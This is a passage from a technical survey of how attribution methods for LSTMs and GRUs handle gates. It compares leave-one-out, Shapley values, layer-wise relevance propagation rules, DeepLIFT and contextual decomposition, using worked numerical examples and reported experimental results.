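With leave-one-out scores, this subtraction gives the interaction the wrong sign. In the two-word example, the phrase scores 0.119 and the subtraction gives $0.119 - (-0.381) - 0.119 = +0.381$. The phrase's score includes the interaction once and the scores of its parts include it twice, so the difference is minus the interaction. Subtracting the phrase's score from the sum of its parts' scores gives the correct −0.381. In Murdoch and colleagues' results, the leave-one-out interactions for positive and negative negations overlapped around zero. The sign reversal can't explain this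 overlap, because flipping the sign of every score wouldn't remove it.

Jin and colleagues avoid the double counting by redefining a part's score. Their method, sampling and occlusion, draws replacements for the words around a phrase from a language model, measures the effect of blanking the phrase in each new context, and averages the results. If the replacements in the two-word example averaged to a half-open gate and a signal of zero, the signal word would score 0.5 and the gate word 0. Subtracting both from the phrase's 0.119 gives −0.381, which has the right sign.

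They compared phrase scores with people's sentiment ratings, which tests plausibility more than faithfulness. For an LSTM trained on film reviews, the correlation was 0.49 for plain occlusion and 0.56 with sampling. But scoring each phrase by the LSTM's output on that phrase alone also gave 0.56. So for phrases in this network, the gain seems to come from removing the original context, with little added by sampling a new one.

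### Unnatural inputs

All these scores depend on how the network responds to a blank, which may never have appeared in training. Training sets an LSTM's biases to work with real words, so they may not produce neutral gate values when the word vector is zero. Arras and colleagues suspect that leave-one-out failed on a subtraction task because the network had always received two numbers in training and then received only one.

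In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) show that blanking the comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun" can lower the probability of the correct class from 0.979 to 0.890. They propose replacing a word with the alternatives that BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, predicts as likely in that position. The average output over these alternatives, weighted by their probabilities, then serves as the output without the word. For networks trained on film reviews, words that people had marked as neutral had an average score of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 when words were replaced with zeros.

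When the context makes a word almost certain, this remedy gives it a score close to zero, whatever the word does in the network, because the original sentence dominates the average. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) show this in *Double Trouble* with "hot air balloons", where BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. The word's score stayed near zero even after they randomised the classifier's weights. They also found that Kim and colleagues' main test favoured the new method because it too used BERT to replace words. Across three datasets, they found no evidence that the new method was better than omission. However, their classifiers were all based on BERT, so the results may not hold for LSTMs.

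Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that a drop in output after blanking a word is a real fact about the trained network. They object that the network did not learn from its training data how to respond to the blank, so its response depends heavily on its random initial weights and on design choices, even though people expect a score to reflect what the network learned.

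Hase and colleagues therefore add a copy of each training example with most of its words blanked and the label unchanged. This lowered the accuracy of transformers by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. It is a sensible precaution when training a new network, but retraining an existing one produces a different network, whose scores need not explain the original.

### The Shapley value

Leave-one-out always removes a word from the full sentence. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, also considers what the word adds to smaller sets of words. Start from the baseline, put the words in one at a time, and record how much the output changes when each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. In the notation of *Verified SHAP* (2026), with $T$ words,

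$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(T-|S|-1)!}{T!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

Here $v(S)$ is the output with only the words in $S$ in place, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those words come before word $i$. The order determines only when each word replaces its blank, and every word keeps its position in the sentence.

The words in the two-word example can be added in two orders. If the signal word comes first, it adds 0.5 and the gate word then adds −0.381. If the gate word comes first, it adds 0 and the signal word then adds 0.119. The averages are 0.310 for the signal word and −0.190 for the gate word, so each average includes half of the interaction. Completeness always holds because the changes in any order add up to the full change from the baseline, and so do their averages.

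| Method | Signal word | Gate word | Sum (output: 0.119) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.119 | −0.381 | −0.262 |
| Omission | 0.119 | −0.881 | −0.762 |
| Shapley value, zero vectors | 0.310 | −0.190 | 0.119 |
| Shapley value, deleted words | 0.560 | −0.440 | 0.119 |

In general, the Shapley value divides each $I(S)$ equally among the words in $S$, whereas leave-one-out gives the full $I(S)$ to each word. Equal division also fixes the redundancy failure, since two inputs that are each enough to produce an output of 1 get 0.5 each. A saturated gate is less of a problem for Shapley values than for integrated gradients. With $u=-20$, the Shapley values are 0.25 and −0.25, so they still show both the evidence and its erasure even though the output is almost zero.

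But Shapley values make the problem of unnatural inputs worse. The formula gives equal total weight to every size of $S$, so on average half of the other words are blank when a word is added. Some versions, such as *Verified SHAP*, fill the gaps with values from other examples and average the outputs. This avoids zeros but can combine values that would never occur together.

### The cost, and ways to reduce it

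For $T$ words, leave-one-out takes $T+1$ runs of the network, including the one on the full text. Exact Shapley values need the output for every subset of the words, which takes $2^T$ runs. A 20-word sentence therefore takes 21 runs with leave-one-out and 1,048,576 with exact Shapley values. The exact calculation is infeasible for 160 words, the average length of a Yelp review in Murdoch and colleagues' data.

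A general shortcut is also unlikely. Marzouk and Bassan (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, note that computing Shapley values is NP-hard for neural networks, so no known algorithm runs in polynomial time in the worst case. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves hardness for a simple class of recurrent networks even when the inputs are statistically independent. In contrast, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, give an efficient exact method for weighted automata, recurrent models that multiply their state by a fixed matrix for each symbol they read. Multiplication across time steps therefore does not by itself make the calculation hard.

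In practice people estimate the values. One way is to average over a sample of random orders, at a cost of about $T$ runs per order. Another, KernelSHAP, fits a linear model with one coefficient per word to the outputs for a sample of subsets. A subset of $k$ words out of $T$ gets the weight

$$\frac{T-1}{\binom{T}{k}\,k\,(T-k)},$$

and the fit must match the output exactly for the empty and the full set. With all subsets included, the coefficients are the Shapley values. In the two-word example, they must sum to 0.119 while staying as close as possible to the stand-alone outputs of 0.5 and 0. The least-squares solution lowers each by half of 0.381, which gives 0.310 and −0.190 again.

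### Shapley values for recurrent networks

KernelSHAP leaves the hidden state fixed and gives earlier inputs no credit when it is applied only to the current input of a recurrent network. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) instead replaces parts of the whole sequence with average values from the training data. The replaced part can be a time step, a feature across all time steps, or a single feature at a single step.

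*TimeSHAP* groups old time steps together to limit the number of subsets. It moves a split point backwards from the end of the sequence and, at each position, computes exact Shapley values for the older and newer parts, which takes only four subsets. Once the older part's score falls below a chosen threshold, all its steps share a single score.

Bento and colleagues applied this to a GRU that detects account takeovers at banks. For sequences flagged as fraud, they could reduce the number of steps scored separately to 10% of the original sequence length, and the latest event contributed 41% of the network's score on average. The client's age also received a high attribution, and a later audit found that the system wrongly flagged older clients more often.

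The grouping is risky in a gated network, though, because large contributions of opposite sign can add up to a small total. If the old steps contained the two-word example with $u=-20$, their total would be almost zero and the method would group them. The explanation would then omit both the 0.25 for the signal and the −0.25 for its erasure.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends *TimeSHAP* to networks that make a prediction at every time step, using data from intensive-care patients. It explains each prediction from the steps up to that point, so a doctor could see how the reasons change during a patient's stay. Longer stays require more explanations, and so more computation.

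A faster approach replaces the repeated runs with a backward pass. *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026) uses one such method, DeepExplainer, to score past returns and trading volumes in a network that forecasts financial markets. DeepExplainer builds on Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through each layer and can approximate Shapley values. But Arras and colleagues report that DeepLIFT was not designed for multiplicative connections. Using it on an LSTM therefore requires a rule for dividing credit between a gate and its signal, which isn't needed when the whole network is rerun.

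## Layer-wise relevance propagation and its rules for gates

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is another backward method that needs a rule for gates. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for image classifiers. It passes the network's raw score for the target class back through the network, dividing it at every layer among the units that produced it. The amount a unit receives is its relevance, and the amount a word vector receives is the word's attribution score. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) extended LRP to LSTMs and GRUs by adding a rule for products.

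### From the logit back to the words

The backward pass begins by setting the relevance of the target logit to the logit's own value, and the relevance of every other logit to zero. Most of the later steps go through weighted sums. If a unit has the value $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, then input $i$ supplied $z_i w_{ij}$ of it, and the epsilon rule gives that input a matching share of the unit's relevance $R_j$:

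$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}.$$

The small positive number $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero.

Suppose contributions of 3 and −1 give a unit the value 2, and the unit has a relevance of 4. Ignoring $\epsilon$, its inputs get 6 and −2. The input that lowered the sum gets the opposite sign, so LRP scores can separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. When contributions nearly cancel, the scores can become very large. With 3 and −2.9, the value is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 is split into 30 and −29. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.1 doubles the denominator and reduces the shares to 15 and −14.5, but these sum to 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost. Arras and colleagues used a much smaller $\epsilon$ of 0.001.

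A tanh or sigmoid function has only one input, the sum it is applied to, and LRP passes all of its relevance to that input. Saturation therefore doesn't shrink relevance the way it shrinks a gradient. When the input to a tanh is 3, its slope is about 0.01, so backpropagation keeps about 1% of the gradient, while LRP keeps all of the relevance.

Each step passes on the relevance it receives, so the scores of all the words should add up to the logit. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues compare this conservation to Kirchhoff's law, under which the electric current entering a junction equals the current leaving it. Some relevance is lost to the stabiliser $\epsilon$ and to the bias $b_j$, which takes a share but has no input to pass it on to. A variant in the 2017 paper, off by default, spreads the bias's share evenly over the unit's inputs. This restores the total, but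 it credits the words with something the network would have added to any sentence.

LRP takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the text is. It needs no baseline, since it explains the logit itself rather than a change from a reference output. Zero still has a special role, because a unit with the value zero contributes nothing to a weighted sum and so gets no relevance from it.

### Four rules for a product

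The epsilon rule works because a sum has parts. A product has none, so LRP needs a convention. Let $z_g$ be the value of the gate, $z_s$ the value of the signal and $R$ the relevance of their product. Researchers have used four rules:

| Rule | Gate gets | Signal gets |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | $0$ | $R$ |
| Proportional | $\frac{z_g}{z_g+z_s}R$ | $\frac{z_s}{z_g+z_s}R$ |
| Absolute | $\frac{\lvert z_g\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert}R$ | $\frac{\lvert z_s\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert}R$ |
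| Equal shares | $\frac12 R$ | $\frac12 R$ |

All four conserve relevance, so conservation can't decide between them.

The signal-take-all rule comes from the 2017 paper. The proportional rule comes from Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), who applied LRP to a Chinese–English translation system built from GRUs in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*. They wanted to know which words influenced a given hidden state, so they started the backward pass from the values of hidden units as well as from the output side. They give the product formula without a derivation. It has the same form as the rule for weighted sums, with the two factors in place of the weighted inputs.

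*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proposed equal shares and also gave a derivation of the proportional rule. The derivation linearizes $x_1x_2$ at a point $(a,a)$, which gives the first-order terms $a(x_1-a)$ and $a(x_2-a)$. Dividing each term by their sum and letting $a$ go to zero leaves $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$ and $x_2/(x_1+x_2)$. The argument is loose because the terms themselves vanish in this limit and only their ratio remains. It also assumes that both factors are positive, but the candidate in a standard LSTM is a tanh output and is often negative.

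In the two-word example, the gate's value is 0.119, the signal's value is 1 and the output is 0.119. The gate's relevance passes unchanged through the sigmoid to the gate word. Rounded to three places, the scores are:

| Rule | Signal word | Gate word |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0.119 | 0 |
| Proportional | 0.107 | 0.013 |
| Absolute | 0.107 | 0.013 |
| Equal shares | 0.060 | 0.060 |

The gate word removed three quarters of the evidence for "positive", but none of the rules gives it a negative score. Signal-take-all gives it zero, and the other three count it as evidence for the class it suppressed. This happens whenever the signal is positive, because every rule then divides a positive quantity into shares that are zero or more, so LRP cannot represent suppression by a gate. If the gate word shuts the gate completely, the product is zero and both words get zero under every rule,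 so the explanation doesn't show that there was evidence or that the gate removed it.

Equal shares also give the gate word half the credit even when it is almost indistinguishable from a blank. As the word's input shrinks towards zero, the output approaches 0.5 and the word's score approaches 0.25.

The proportional rule is unstable when the signal is negative. If the signal were −0.13, the output would be −0.015 and the denominator $z_g+z_s$ would be −0.011. The gate word would get 0.171 and the signal word −0.187, both more than ten times the output in magnitude. In a sentiment experiment, Arras and colleagues needed a stabiliser of 0.2 for this rule, the lowest value they tried that kept it numerically stable, while 0.001 was enough for the other rules. Absolute shares avoid the problem because the terms in their denominator can't cancel.

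Both rules also compare quantities that have no common scale. When an open gate of 0.9 passes a weak signal of 0.1, the gate receives 90% of the credit. If the network stored the same signal at ten times the size and divided by ten afterwards, its output would be identical, but the gate's share would fall to 47%. Under signal-take-all and equal shares, this rescaling would not change how the credit is split.

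### The argument for signal-take-all

The first premise is that the LSTM's designers meant gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. If a network uses its gates this way, the content of an explanation should come from the signals they control.

The second premise is that the rule takes the gate's value into account, although it appears not to. Arras and colleagues point out in the 2017 paper that the gate has already scaled the product in the forward pass. When several products enter a sum, as they do in the cell state, the epsilon rule gives each one relevance in proportion to its size, so a signal behind a nearly shut gate gets little. This is correct for the signal. In the two-word example, the signal word gets 0.119 instead of the 0.5 it would produce alone. But this shows only that the gate affects the signal's score. The argument still relies on the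 first premise to settle whether the word that set the gate should get a score of its own.

The 2019 chapter adds a mathematical justification from deep Taylor decomposition, a framework that derives LRP rules by approximating each unit's relevance with a first-order Taylor expansion. Let $a$ and $b$ be the inputs to the gate's sigmoid and the signal's tanh. The chapter models the relevance of the product as

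$$\hat R(a,b) = \sigma(a)\,\tanh(b)\,C,$$

where the constant $C$ makes the model match the actual relevance at the observed point. The expansion has to start from a root, a point where $\hat R$ is zero, so that the first-order terms account for the whole relevance. A sigmoid is never zero, so every root has $b=0$, and the nearest one to the observed point is $(a,0)$, with the gate left as it is and the signal removed. The two first-order terms there are

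$$\underbrace{\sigma'(a)\tanh(0)\,C\,(a-a)}_{\text{gate}} = 0, \qquad \underbrace{\sigma(a)\tanh'(0)\,C\,(b-0)}_{\text{signal}} = \sigma(a)\,b\,C .$$

The gate gets nothing and the signal gets everything, as in signal-take-all.

The amounts don't quite match, however, because the signal's term contains $b$ while the relevance to be shared out contains $\tanh(b)$. At $b=0.5$ the term is 8% too large, and at $b=2$, where the tanh is saturating, it is more than twice too large. Arras and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and note that it disappears if a linear or rectified linear unit replaces the tanh. For a standard LSTM, the derivation supports the direction of the rule better than the exact amount it assigns.

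A more serious weakness is that expanding at a root guarantees that the gate gets no credit. The signal is zero at every root, so changing the gate there changes nothing, and a first-order expansion gives it zero relevance. In the two-word example, the signal has no tanh, so the expansion at the nearest root is exact and gives 0.119 to the signal word and 0 to the gate word. Expanding at $(0,0)$ instead, where the gate is half open, gives 0.5 to the signal word and still 0 to the gate word. The remainder of −0.381 is the interaction, and the gate's whole effect is in these higher-order terms, which the method drops.

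### How relevance shrinks along the cell state

Applying these rules repeatedly shows how LRP treats memory. Take one coordinate of the cell, $c_T = f_T c_{T-1} + i_T g_T$, and let $\kappa = R_{c_T}/c_T$ be the relevance per unit of cell value. With no stabiliser, the epsilon rule gives $\kappa\, i_T g_T$ to the new content and $\kappa f_T c_{T-1}$ to the old memory. Signal-take-all then passes the first amount to the candidate $g_T$ and the second to $c_{T-1}$, so the old cell state has a relevance of $\kappa f_T$ per unit. Repeating the step back to word $j$ gives

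$$R_{g_j} = \kappa\,\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k\Big)\, i_j\, g_j .$$

Apart from the factor $\kappa$, this is the word's own term in the expansion of the cell state. Murdoch and Szlam built their scores on the same term.

Relevance falls exponentially with distance unless the forget gates stay close to 1, which the 2019 chapter treats as a problem to avoid through the model's design. This decay is less worrying than the vanishing gradient, though, because the formula contains no derivatives of tanh or sigmoid units. A word's score shrinks only through forgetting, which shrank the word's content in the memory by the same factor. However, the scores omit the cause of the forgetting, because a later word that lowered $f_k$ gets no negative score for doing so.

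The derivation assumes that each candidate depends only on the current word. In an ordinary LSTM, the candidate $g_j$ also depends on the hidden state $h_{j-1}$, so part of its relevance flows to that state and from there to earlier words. A word such as "not" can therefore get a score under signal-take-all, but the score reflects only what the word adds to its own candidate or later ones and omits its effect on later gates.

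### Gradient times input with the gates held constant

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that LRP gives the same result as gradient times input when every activation function is piecewise linear. Arras and colleagues, in their 2019 comparison of methods for recurrent networks, objected to treating the two as equivalent in general, because LSTMs contain tanh units and products. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, gave a full set of proofs of what has to change for the two to be equal. Each proof concerns a single operation, so the proofs cover LSTMs as well as transformers.

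For a product $z = z_g z_s$, the trick is to hold the gate constant during the backward pass. The forward pass still computes the same value, but backpropagation treats $z_g$ as a fixed number. Suppose that relevance at the product equals its value times its gradient, $R = z\,\partial F/\partial z$. Then

$$z_s\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_s} = z_s z_g \frac{\partial F}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial z} = R, \qquad z_g\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_g} = 0,$$

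which is signal-take-all. Weighted sums need no change. The gradient of an input to a sum is $\sum_j w_{ij}\,\partial F/\partial z_j$, and multiplying it by $z_i$ gives the epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 0$. For an activation function $\phi$, the method writes $\phi(z)$ as $z$ times the ratio $\phi(z)/z$ and holds the ratio constant. For a tanh at 3, backpropagation then multiplies by 0.33 instead of the true slope of 0.01.

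LRP therefore needs only ordinary backpropagation with a few quantities frozen. This avoids dividing by near-zero sums, so it needs no stabiliser. The identity also explains why relevance is conserved. With its gates and ratios frozen, the network is linear in the word vectors apart from its biases, and gradient times input is exact for a linear function.

In the two-word example, signal-take-all freezes the gate, which removes the gate word's gradient-times-input score of −0.210. The total is then correct, because the signal word's remaining score of 0.119 exactly equals the output, but the removed score was the only one that showed the suppression.

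The same paper also expresses equal shares this way, by splitting the product into two halves and freezing one, so that each factor gets half the usual gradient. If nothing were frozen, each factor would get the full $R$ and every product would double the relevance. This happened in an early test of LRP on LSTMs by Ancona and colleagues, who sent relevance through products by standard backpropagation. Arras and colleagues therefore regard the test's results for recurrent networks as inconclusive.

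### The Moneybag experiment

The first premise, that gates are not information, is an empirical claim about trained networks, and it is false for a network described in the 2019 chapter. The task is a small game in which an agent moves left or right on a one-dimensional grid and can pick up a moneybag and coins. Coins count only if the agent already has the moneybag, and all the reward arrives at the end of the game. Arras and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict this reward from the sequence of events, with four binary features at each step: one for the moneybag, one for a coin and one for each direction of movement. They then used LRP to find which steps the prediction depended on.

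The network learned to count coins in a memory cell and to store whether the agent had the moneybag, which it used to open the counter's input gate. With signal-take-all, the coins got relevance and the moneybag got none, although the coins would have been worthless without it. With the proportional rule or equal shares, the moneybag and the moves that led to it got relevance. When the agent collected coins but never the moneybag, the coins got no relevance.

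The two rules that detected the moneybag didn't conserve relevance completely. A small amount stayed in the cell, mainly because of the input gate at the first step. That gate depends only on its bias and an empty hidden state, so its relevance can't be passed back to any input.

Equal shares do well here and badly in the two-word example because they can give only positive credit when the product is positive. Suppose the input gate is 0.02 without the moneybag and 0.95 with it, and one coin has a candidate value of 1, so the output is 0.95. Ignoring biases, equal shares give 0.475 each to the coin and the moneybag, close to the Shapley values of 0.485 and 0.465. The moneybag deserves positive credit because it opens the gate, but a word that closes a gate also gets positive credit when it should get negative credit.

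The experiment is only an illustration, since it shows relevance for individual games without an error rate over many games. The network was also specially designed so that candidates receive only information from the current step and gates receive only information from the past. The moneybag could therefore change the value of a later coin only through a gate. A standard LSTM could also pass that information through the candidate, where signal-take-all would pick it up. Still, the chapter reports a hint that ordinary LSTMs also store content in their gates, because the results of signal-take-all on its arithmetic tasks got worse as the networks gained more memory cells.

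### LSTM cells designed for relevance

The special design came from RUDDER, a method for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. When the reward arrives long after the actions that earned it, learning is slow. Arjona-Medina and colleagues train an LSTM to predict the final reward from the whole sequence, use an attribution method to divide the prediction among the steps, and pay each step its share immediately. This requires scores whose meaning is clear at every step, so they simplified the LSTM to suit the attribution method:

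$$
\begin{aligned}
g_t &= \alpha\,\sigma(W_g x_t + b_g), & i_t &= \sigma(V_i h_{t-1} + b_i), & c_t &= c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t,\\
o_t &= \sigma(V_o h_{t-1} + b_o), & h_t &= o_t \odot \alpha' \tanh(c_t). &&
\end{aligned}
$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ are small whole numbers that set the range of the candidate and the output.

There is no forget gate, so old content doesn't fade. The candidate uses a sigmoid and is always positive, so contributions to the cell can't cancel. Because they can only add up, the memory would drift upwards over a long sequence, and negative biases on the candidate and the input gate keep both near zero unless something pushes them up. The current input enters only through the candidate, so relevance can reach it by only one path. Under signal-take-all, the relevance $R$ of a final cell state is then divided as

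$$R_{g_t} = \frac{i_t g_t}{\sum_{\tau} i_\tau g_\tau}\,R .$$

Every share lies between 0 and 1 and the shares add up to 1.

This makes the division well defined by limiting what the network can do. A cell can't erase anything, so the two-word example can't arise. A cell also can't hold evidence of both signs, so the network has to keep evidence against an outcome in separate cells with negative output weights. Arras and colleagues expect that such a network may need more memory cells to match a standard LSTM. The input gate still multiplies a signal, and the RUDDER paper warns that using gates while giving them no relevance may cause inconsistencies. The Moneybag network, which also lacks the output gate, is an example of this restricted design.

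The simplest design in the series has no gates, only $c_t = c_{t-1} + g_t$. According to the 2019 chapter, it can still solve sequential problems. But its final state is a sum of terms that each depend on one input, so reordering the inputs doesn't change it. The design can therefore use order only if the inputs encode their positions.

In the end RUDDER's main experiments didn't use LRP. Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered it along with integrated gradients, but both let later events influence the score of an earlier step, which can make the redistributed rewards highly variable. They preferred to have the LSTM predict the final reward after every step and to score each step by the change in the prediction:

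$$a_t = F(x_1,\dots,x_t) - F(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

These scores are complete because the intermediate predictions cancel in the sum. Applied to the cell value in the two-word example, the method gives the signal word a score of 1 and the gate word a score of $0.119 - 1 = -0.881$, so it does show the suppression. But it assigns every interaction to the later word, and it needs meaningful intermediate outputs, which a classifier trained only on complete sentences may not produce.

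The input also had to change, because a game state often records what has already happened. The LSTM could use the record in the last state instead of the action that caused the event, and a correct attribution would then credit the last step. Using the differences between consecutive states as input prevents this, because each event appears only once.

Across 52 Atari games, the agent ended with a higher average score with redistributed rewards than without them in 29 games and a lower one in 23. The gains were largest in games where rewards came late. These results are weak evidence of how faithful the attribution scores were, because a better division of the reward only speeds up learning, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that even a poor division leaves the best strategy unchanged.

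### DeepLIFT with gates as weights

DeepLIFT resembles LRP but divides up the change in output from a baseline instead of the output itself. With bars for values in the baseline run, the rule for a weighted sum is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(z_i - \bar z_i)\,w_{ij}}{z_j - \bar z_j}\,R_j ,$$

usually with a stabiliser in the denominator. The bias is the same in both runs and cancels, so it takes no share. For an activation function $\phi$, as Ancona and colleagues show, DeepLIFT amounts to backpropagation with the slope replaced by

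$$\frac{\phi(z) - \phi(\bar z)}{z - \bar z},$$

the average slope between the baseline and the actual input. For a gate whose input moves from 0 to −6, this is 0.083, more than thirty times the slope at −6. *Not Just a Black Box* presents this as a way to handle the saturated gates of recurrent networks.

That still leaves the product of gate and signal without a rule, and Shrikumar and colleagues listed the application to recurrent networks as an open question. Poerner and colleagues answered it by treating each gate as a weight that changes between time steps, so only the signal counts as an input and the gate gets no relevance, as in signal-take-all. They did the same for LRP, and cited the test by Ancona and colleagues as a reason for leaving gates out. That test doubled the relevance at each product, so it is weak evidence against giving gates a share. However, later tests on standard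 LSTMs do favour signal-take-all over the other three rules.

With a baseline, the omission has a cost that is easy to write down. The change in a product splits exactly into two parts:

$$z_g z_s - \bar z_g \bar z_s = z_g\,(z_s - \bar z_s) + \bar z_s\,(z_g - \bar z_g).$$

Treating the gate as a fixed weight keeps the first part and drops the second. In the two-word example, the baseline signal is zero, so the second part is zero and the scores are again 0.119 and 0. If the baseline kept the signal at 1 and blanked only the gate word, the outputs would differ by −0.381. That difference would all be in the second part, so the rule would assign none of it to either word. Completeness therefore fails whenever the signal isn't zero in the baseline run. This is common in a trained LSTM because its biases put nonzero values into memory even when every word vector is zero.

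The same change can also be split into $\bar z_g(z_s - \bar z_s)$ for the signal and $z_s(z_g - \bar z_g)$ for the gate. With the all-zero baseline, this split gives the signal word 0.5 and the gate word −0.381. Averaging the two splits gives the Shapley values, 0.310 and −0.190. A backward pass can therefore assign a gate negative credit if it has the gate's baseline value.

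## Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition (CD) works forwards through the LSTM, whereas LRP and DeepLIFT work backwards from the output. CD splits every state into a part that comes from a chosen phrase alone and a part that involves anything else. An interaction between the phrase and another word can stay in the second part, so CD doesn't have to divide it between them. CD builds on a simpler method for scoring single words.

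### Cell decomposition and cell difference

The simpler method, cell decomposition, starts from the unrolled cell state, $c_T=\sum_j e_j$, where $e_j$ is what the network added to the cell state at word $j$, scaled down by the later forget gates.

The logit depends on $c_T$ through a tanh, so multiplying each term by the output weights would not give scores that sum to the logit. Murdoch and Szlam instead add the terms one at a time, in the order of the words, and give each word the change it causes:

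$$E_j = w_c^\top\Big(o_T\odot\Big[\tanh\Big(\sum_{k\le j} e_k\Big)-\tanh\Big(\sum_{k<j} e_k\Big)\Big]\Big).$$

In the sum of these scores the intermediate values cancel, which leaves the logit.

Their cruder score, cell difference, uses the cell state as it stood just after each word:

$$D_j = w_c^\top\big(o_T\odot[\tanh(c_j)-\tanh(c_{j-1})]\big).$$

These scores also sum to the logit, but a word keeps its full score even if the network erases the word's content one step later. This caused the false positives mentioned earlier.

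The two-word example has no tanh or output gate, so the scores are simple differences. Cell difference gives the signal word 1 and the gate word −0.881, the same as RUDDER's step-by-step scores. Cell decomposition gives the signal word 0.119 and the gate word 0, since the gate word adds nothing to the cell. These scores are the same as those from signal-take-all LRP. Cell difference therefore shows the suppression, but its score for the signal word includes evidence that is mostly gone by the end, while cell decomposition shows only the evidence that remains.

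Adding the terms in reading order also favours early words when the tanh saturates. If two words each add 3 to a cell coordinate, the first gets credit for 0.995 of the tanh output and the second for 0.005.

### Rules extracted from the scores

Murdoch and Szlam tested the two scores by using them to build a classifier that a person can read. The exponential of a word's score is the factor by which the word multiplies the class's unnormalised probability $e^{y_c}$, so a neutral word has a factor of 1. They collected phrases of consecutive words whose factors all exceeded 1.1 for some class. For each phrase, they multiplied the factors of its words, averaged the product over all the phrase's occurrences, and divided the average for one class by the average for the other. The classifier checks the phrases in descending order of this ratio and returns the class of the first one it finds in the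 text.

| Test accuracy | Yelp reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3% | 87.3% |
| Rules from cell decomposition | 86.5% | 76.2% |
| Rules from cell difference | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| Rules from gradients | 65.0% | 68.0% |

The correction for forgetting helped on Yelp, but cell difference did slightly better on the film reviews. Yelp reviews are much longer, so more forget gates come between a word and the output. The corrected scores also did better overall on the questions about films, but the gap depended on the type of question. Rules from cell decomposition gave the correct genre 65% of the time, against 42% for cell difference, while both methods gave the correct release year 84% of the time.

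The table measures agreement with the reviewers' ratings, not with the LSTM's predictions. A method that picked out typical sentiment phrases would score well even if those phrases had not driven the predictions. The rules also fail where context matters. For example, they match "gets the job done" in a sentence that goes on to call the film "a sleepy afternoon rental". The LSTM correctly labels this sentence negative.

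Murdoch's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing* (2019), covers both cell decomposition and CD. It compares word scores from cell decomposition with cell-difference scores on a question about who starred in *West Is West*. Cell decomposition picked out "it stars" and the actor's name and gave most other words a factor of 1, while the cell-difference scores varied widely. This is a single example, but it fits the explanation that unforgotten content adds noise.

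Like signal-take-all, cell decomposition treats the gate values as given, so a word gets no credit for erasing earlier content. It also ignores a word's influence on later steps through the hidden state. In "not interesting", it attributes all of $i_2 g_2$ to "interesting", including any effect "not" had on that step's input gate and candidate.

### An additive method for GRUs

Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, extended the idea to other recurrent networks with a method called REAT. They write the update of the hidden state as

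$$h_t = \alpha_t\odot h_{t-1} + \tilde h_t ,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the fraction of the old state that survives and $\tilde h_t$ is what the current word adds. A GRU has exactly this form, with $\alpha_t = 1-z_t$. The score of a phrase from word $q$ to word $r$ is then

$$S = w_c^\top\Big(\Big[h_r - \Big(\prod_{j=q}^{r}\alpha_j\Big)\odot h_{q-1}\Big]\odot\prod_{k=r+1}^{T}\alpha_k\Big).$$

The square brackets hold what the phrase added by the time it ended, and the last product is the share that later steps keep.

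An LSTM does not fit this form, because its hidden state passes through a tanh and an output gate. Du and colleagues use the approximation $\alpha_t = f_t\odot o_t/o_{t-1}$. This ratio looks dangerous, since it can be far above 1 when the output gate opens suddenly. But all the output gates except the last cancel in the full formula, and a single word's score becomes

$$w_c^\top\Big(o_T\odot\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k\Big)\odot\big[\tanh(c_j)-f_j\odot\tanh(c_{j-1})\big]\Big).$$

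On an LSTM, REAT therefore differs from cell decomposition only in applying the forget gates after the tanh instead of before it. The scores still sum to the logit, so the approximation affects only how the logit is divided among the words. In the two-word example, REAT gives the same scores, 0.119 and 0.

To test REAT, Du and colleagues took 142 film-review sentences with two clauses joined by "but", deleted the clause that each method scored higher, and measured the fall in the predicted probability. For an LSTM, the average fall was 0.318 with REAT, 0.253 with integrated gradients, and 0.207 with a version of REAT that ignores forgetting. The comparison between the two versions of REAT is the most useful because they differ only in whether they account for forgetting. For a GRU, REAT scored only slightly higher than gradient times input, at 0.311 to 0.301. The test did not include omission,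 which would have got the highest possible result by definition because it scores a clause by the same change that the test measures.

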